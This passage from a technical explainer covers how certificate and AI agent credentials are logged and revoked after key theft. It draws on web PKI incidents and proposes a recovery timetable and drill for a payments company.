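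Attentive owners can cut the delay to days. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how attackers compromised the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa in September 2026 and obtained certificates for several Google sites. According to Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, the CAs revoked most of the false certificates for Google sites four to six days after issuing them. Google also used the logs to find other victims and blocked their false certificates in Chrome. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* puts the total found in the logs at 32.

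Google had no reason to think these CAs had done anything wrong, since the attackers controlled the domains' records at the time. Public logs can therefore expose permissions that an honest authority granted on false evidence. They can also provide some reassurance, as when Chrome's team found no rogue certificates from eMudhra's weak keys.

### What a log of agent credentials would need

In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) propose a similar log for AI agents. A registration authority checks that an agent's operator controls a domain name, issues a certificate for the exact version of the agent's software, and records it in the log. Any change to the software requires a new registration, so an investigator can see which version the operator declared on a given day. The draft was due to expire in October 2026, but GoDaddy, a domain registrar and CA that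 employs one of its authors, already runs a registry based on ANS.

In the design, monitors compare each agent's public records with the log. They can report a mismatch but can't revoke anything, and the registration authority checks each report before it acts. This prevents a rogue monitor from shutting down agents, but it also lets a captured authority ignore an accurate report.

Volume is a problem for any such log. The ANS target is 1,000 registrations an hour. If each of the payments company's 10,000 agents had its own entry, registering them all would take ten hours, and each software update would take another ten. There would be far more tokens than registrations, because agents that renew every hour would use 87.6 million tokens a year. A log can hold that many. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needed only 3 KB of proof for 80 million events. But outsiders would have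 trouble finding one false token among so many.

The company could instead publish its agents' registrations and the authority's public keys but keep its tokens in a private log, protected by the hourly digest it sends to an auditor. The public log should also limit how many entries each issuer can add per day, so that an attacker can't bury a false registration under thousands of harmless ones.

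Privacy limits what the company can publish about its roughly 200 large payments a day. A public entry for the $18,500 approval would show competitors whom the company buys from and what it pays. The company should instead log a digest computed from the approval details and a long random number. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the supplier and amount and test each guess against the digest. The company should give the number only to people entitled to check the payment, such as its auditor.

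Looking up an agent also shows the log's operator who is about to deal with whom. Courtney and colleagues leave the privacy of these queries to other services, but their design lets an agent carry its own proof of inclusion, so the other party can check the proof without contacting the log.

To find forgeries, the regulator would have to compare a log of chip licences with its own records. Website owners look for false certificates because these harm them, but a smuggler with a forged licence has no reason to report it. If each chip received one licence every 6.6 days, 20,000 chips would add only about 3,000 entries a day. The chips would also have to reject any licence without proof of logging, or a thief with the regulator's key could keep forgeries out of the log.

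The log itself can become a single point of failure. Courtney and colleagues warn that if someone stole its signing key, every record in it would become untrustworthy. They propose regularly publishing the log's root on an independent ledger, so that a thief couldn't alter past records unnoticed. They also warn against letting one company run both the registration authority and the log, because an attacker who compromised that company could forge entries with no independent check.

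### The order of recovery

Suppose a monitor reports a token that the payments company's issuer has no record of signing. The company should first confirm the report, since the monitor may be faulty, and copy the relevant logs to a machine the attacker can't reach. Next it should stop the issuer from signing with the affected key, or the attacker may get new permissions as fast as the company cancels old ones. It can then revoke the false permissions or let them expire, replace the trusted key in every verifier, and issue new tokens to its agents. Finally, it has to identify everything the attacker did.

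How much to revoke depends on what the attacker has. If the attacker copied one agent's token and private key, the payment service can block that agent. If the attacker has the issuer's key, the company must stop trusting that key. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) points out that this amounts to revoking every certificate issued to or by the key.

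Expiry limits a wrongful permission only if the legitimate issuer set the expiry time. A thief with the signing key can write a token that lasts ten years, so the payment service should reject any token with a lifetime of more than four hours, even if its signature is valid. The thief could still keep writing new tokens until the service stopped trusting the key.

### Why browsers stopped relying on revocation checks

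Neither of the traditional checks, downloading the CA's list of revoked certificates or asking its server, worked well in browsers. Large CAs' lists grew too big to download while a page was loading, and stored copies went out of date. *zk-X509* (2026) describes how, in a system where certificate holders supply the list themselves, the holder of a revoked certificate can present an older, unexpired list from before the revocation. This usually works for up to 24 hours, the typical time between updates, though some Korean CAs allow 72.

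Asking the CA's server slowed down browsing and revealed to the CA which sites people visited. The server also sometimes failed to answer. If browsers had then refused to load the site, one CA's outage would have blocked every site that used it, so they generally loaded the site anyway. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually also block the browser's request to the CA, so the check often failed during the attacks it was meant to stop. Apple's check on Mac apps has the same weakness.

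Browser makers now send users the most important revocations in compact blocklists, such as Chrome's CRLSets and Firefox's OneCRL. The browser checks the list on the user's device, so an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking the CA's server, and the CA doesn't learn about the visit. But the browser maker decides which revocations its users receive, which makes it another authority.

Giving permissions short lifetimes also limits how long a wrongful one can be used, even in software that never checks for revocations. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, warns that if lifetimes are too short, renewals take the issuer too much effort.

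The status of an agent's credential may pass through several stored copies of a status list before it reaches a verifier. *OpenAgenet* (2026) recommends that each check record where the status came from, when the verifier obtained it, and how fresh it was. After a theft, a payments company could use these records to find payments that went through because a verifier had an old list.

### Getting every verifier to drop a key

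A blocklist protects only the software that reads it. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's weak keys within hours, but existing programs written in the Go programming language remained exposed until their developers rebuilt them with a new version of Go. The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) explains that Go's standard verifier doesn't check for revocations or read the browsers' lists. On 20 October 2026, three days after Firefox had blocked most of the keys, the Go team released a version that rejected them.

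Apple did not fix several command-line tools built into its Mac operating system until 9 November, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). An attacker could have targeted these tools more than three weeks after browsers were safe.

The Go team blocked public keys rather than individual certificates, so the block also covers a new certificate for the same key. But the update has no setting to turn the block off, and it may break private systems that deliberately trust one of the keys. The payments company should likewise block a stolen key by its digest, but let two managers reverse a mistaken block.

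Routine changes, such as software updates, need a slower method of revocation. GoDaddy's *why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours before the system revokes an agent's old version, so that customers have time to switch. If a key were stolen, the same delay would give the thief up to three more days to use it.

### Removing an authority that many people depend on

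It is hardest to stop trusting a key when it belongs to an authority with many customers. Google estimated that Symantec's certificate authorities accounted for more than 30% of valid website certificates in 2015. In March 2017, Google announced that it no longer had confidence in Symantec's practices, after an investigation into 127 certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Blocking all of Symantec's certificates immediately would have broken a large part of the web.

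Google therefore removed trust in phases. Chrome 66, released in April 2018, rejected Symantec certificates issued before June 2016. Chrome 70, released that October, rejected all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which began issuing replacements from its own systems in December 2017. Even so, Mozilla postponed its final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates. For more than a year and a half, people had to rely on an authority that browser makers didn't trust.

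Entrust's removal was more gradual. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Entrust certificates issued after November 2024, because of concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards. Entrust arranged to keep serving its customers through another CA, SSL.com. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so owners could switch at their next renewal. The changeover took a little over a year because certificates could last up to 398 days. The 47-day limit due in 2029 would shorten it to less than seven weeks.

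This method depends on knowing when a CA issued a certificate, and a dishonest CA could write an earlier date on it. Chrome instead used timestamps from the public logs, which the CA can't backdate by itself. Letting old certificates expire works better when a CA has been careless than when its key has been stolen, because some of the certificates still in use after a theft may be forgeries.

GoDaddy had to replace certificates much faster in October 2026. In its report on Mozilla's *GoDaddy* page, the company explains that an outsider had noticed that its certificates contained different policy information from what its published policy described. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the documents and resumed, but 404,607 certificates it had already issued broke the rules.

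Industry rules gave GoDaddy five days to revoke the certificates. The company told Mozilla that it had immediately activated its mass revocation plan and contacted customers by email, text message and phone. By the deadline on 18 October, it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or 42%. It revoked almost 57,000 more in the next six hours, so its servers were probably not the main obstacle. It seems to have held back because customers, including governments, banks and health services, needed time to install replacements.

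GoDaddy finished the revocations on 21 October, according to *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures* (Baran, 2026), but some customers still weren't ready. The next day, GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that some of Gibraltar's government sites might be unreachable or show security warnings while staff installed new certificates. Baran notes that a replacement can be in a customer's account while the website still uses the old certificate.

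GoDaddy's missed deadline probably did little harm because nobody had stolen a key. If someone had, the company would have had to choose between exposing its customers to forgeries and taking hundreds of thousands of certificates out of service. An authority for AI agents would face the same choice unless its customers could replace credentials automatically.

### Permissions that outlast the agent

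Revoking agent 4127's token may leave its sub-agents working, so the company has to decide which of them should stop. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for this. If G is the network of delegations, starting from trusted roots such as the payments company's authority, and e is the link to cancel, the agents that should lose their permission are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

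After a link is cancelled, software should stop every agent that a root could reach before the cancellation but no root can reach afterwards. Suppose agents 4127 and 5310 share an invoice checker, which delegates to a translation agent at another company. If the payments company cancels 4127's link, software that cancels everything below 4127 would wrongly stop both the checker and the translator, which are still reachable through 5310. If 4127 were the checker's only parent, both should stop, but software that searches only the payments company's records would miss the translator.

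When the company cancels several links at once, the software has to remove all of them before working out who is still connected. If the company cancels 4127's and 5310's links together but the software evaluates each separately, the other link will still authorize the checker each time, and the software will stop nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. Thirteen involved agents with more than one parent, and eight involved sharing between organizations. They chose the workflows, so real systems may share agents more or less often, but the tests show that ordinary software produces these patterns. Their rule does not apply if an attacker has hijacked the invoice checker itself. In that case, the company should block the checker completely, however many honest agents delegate to it.

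Work already in progress is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations may still take effect after the company revokes the agent's token. If Agent 4127 asked the bank at 3:00 to send a payment at 5:00, blocking the agent at 4:00 wouldn't stop the payment.

One proposed remedy is to retire the permission at its source and then have every service put up a "fence", which makes it refuse any action that depends on that permission. The services also have to account for messages passing between them, because a message can still be in transit when two queues are empty. In small simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only retired the permission at its source. When the services also had fences, they blocked the action, even after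 a restart.

The method returns one of three results: the old permission can no longer cause any action, it still can, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "unknown" rather than success. This is the right rule for the payments company, because an outside service that can't confirm its fence may still hold an instruction it could carry out.

Another approach makes delegated permissions lapse unless the parent keeps renewing them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that need regular proof that the parent is still active, which limits how long an orphaned agent can continue. If each agent waited two minutes for a missing proof before stopping, a chain three links long could keep working for up to six minutes. However, a brief fault in one parent could stop every agent below it.

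### A recovery timetable for the payments company

Suppose a thief copies the key that signs the payments company's tokens, called key A here. The payment service and the company's 40 internal services all accept it. They also accept key B, which the company keeps ready in a second HSM. Every five minutes, a program compares the tokens these services have accepted with the issuer's record of the tokens it signed. Recovery might go like this:

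| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | Attack begins | The thief uses the first forged token |
| 2:05 | Detect | The program finds a token missing from the issuer's record and wakes the engineer on call |
| 2:20 | Confirm | The engineer finds that key A's signature is valid but neither the issuer nor the HSM has a record of making it, and copies the logs |
| 2:22 | Stop issuing | The issuer stops signing with key A |
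| 2:25 | Revoke | The payment service and 37 internal services drop key A, which disables forged and honest tokens alike |
| 2:35 | Reissue | 97% of agents are working with new tokens signed by key B |
| 4:30 | Finish replacing the key | An engineer updates the last three services, which read their trusted keys from a file |
| 9:00 | Restore the rest | Staff repair and restart the remaining 300 agents |
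| 5:00 p.m. | Account for the damage | Staff have listed the thief's actions, cancelled pending ones and asked the bank to return payments |
| Friday | Replace the spare | The company creates two new keys at a ceremony and retires key B |

The last step matters because the staff, like Microsoft's after the Storm-0558 attack, may not know how the thief got the key. If the thief could use the same method on the second HSM, key B would be safe only for a short time.

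A thief acting at the agents' usual pace could take 250,000 actions in the 25 minutes before the payment service drops the key. Confirming the alarm takes 15 of those minutes, so the engineer could prevent up to 150,000 false actions by dropping the key as soon as the alarm sounds. The agents would lose about ten minutes of work if the alarm were false, which is worth accepting if the company has shown that it can restore them that quickly. An attacker might trigger false alarms to keep the agents idle, so a second immediate drop on the same day should need a manager's agreement.

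The company can identify the thief's actions by finding those whose tokens don't appear in the issuer's record. Actions that crossed into other companies are harder to trace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign the record of what its own agents did. A company can't easily change a signed record later, though the signature doesn't prove that the record is true. The payments company should compare these records with its bank statements, because an attacker who reached the log might have left some payments out.

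### A drill that tests the timetable

The company should rehearse this recovery twice a year. The drill's organizers could bypass the issuer and use the HSM to sign 50 tokens. The tokens would have valid signatures but wouldn't appear in the issuer's record, like forgeries made with a stolen key. Each would allow a test agent to send $1 to the company's own account. The engineer on call shouldn't know when the drill will start.

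The organizers then send one of the tokens to all 41 services every minute and record when each starts to reject it. The staff have to actually drop the key, or the drill won't show whether the agents can recover. To limit the disruption, the company could start with one group of 1,000 agents that has its own signing key.

| Measure | How to measure it | Result in the timetable | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
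| Time to detect | From the first forged token's use to the alarm | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to last valid false token | From the first use until every service rejects the forgeries | 2 hours 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of agents restored | Agents that complete a real task with a new token | 97% ten minutes after the drop | 99% in ten minutes, all within an hour |
| False actions found | Share of the 50 test payments on the staff's list | Not measured | All |

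The share restored should be measured by completed tasks rather than new tokens issued, because an agent may not be using its new token. Similarly, GoDaddy's customers had replacement certificates ready, but their websites weren't using them.

Later drills should remove something the staff rely on. The organizers could switch off the comparison program and report the false token through customer support, to see whether the report gets lost as the reports to Cloudflare did. They could also schedule a payment before the staff drop the key, hide a forged token behind two sub-agents, or make the second HSM unavailable. Before the first drill, they should search the company's network for any service that accepts tokens but isn't among the 41, because the staff would otherwise leave key A trusted there after a real theft.
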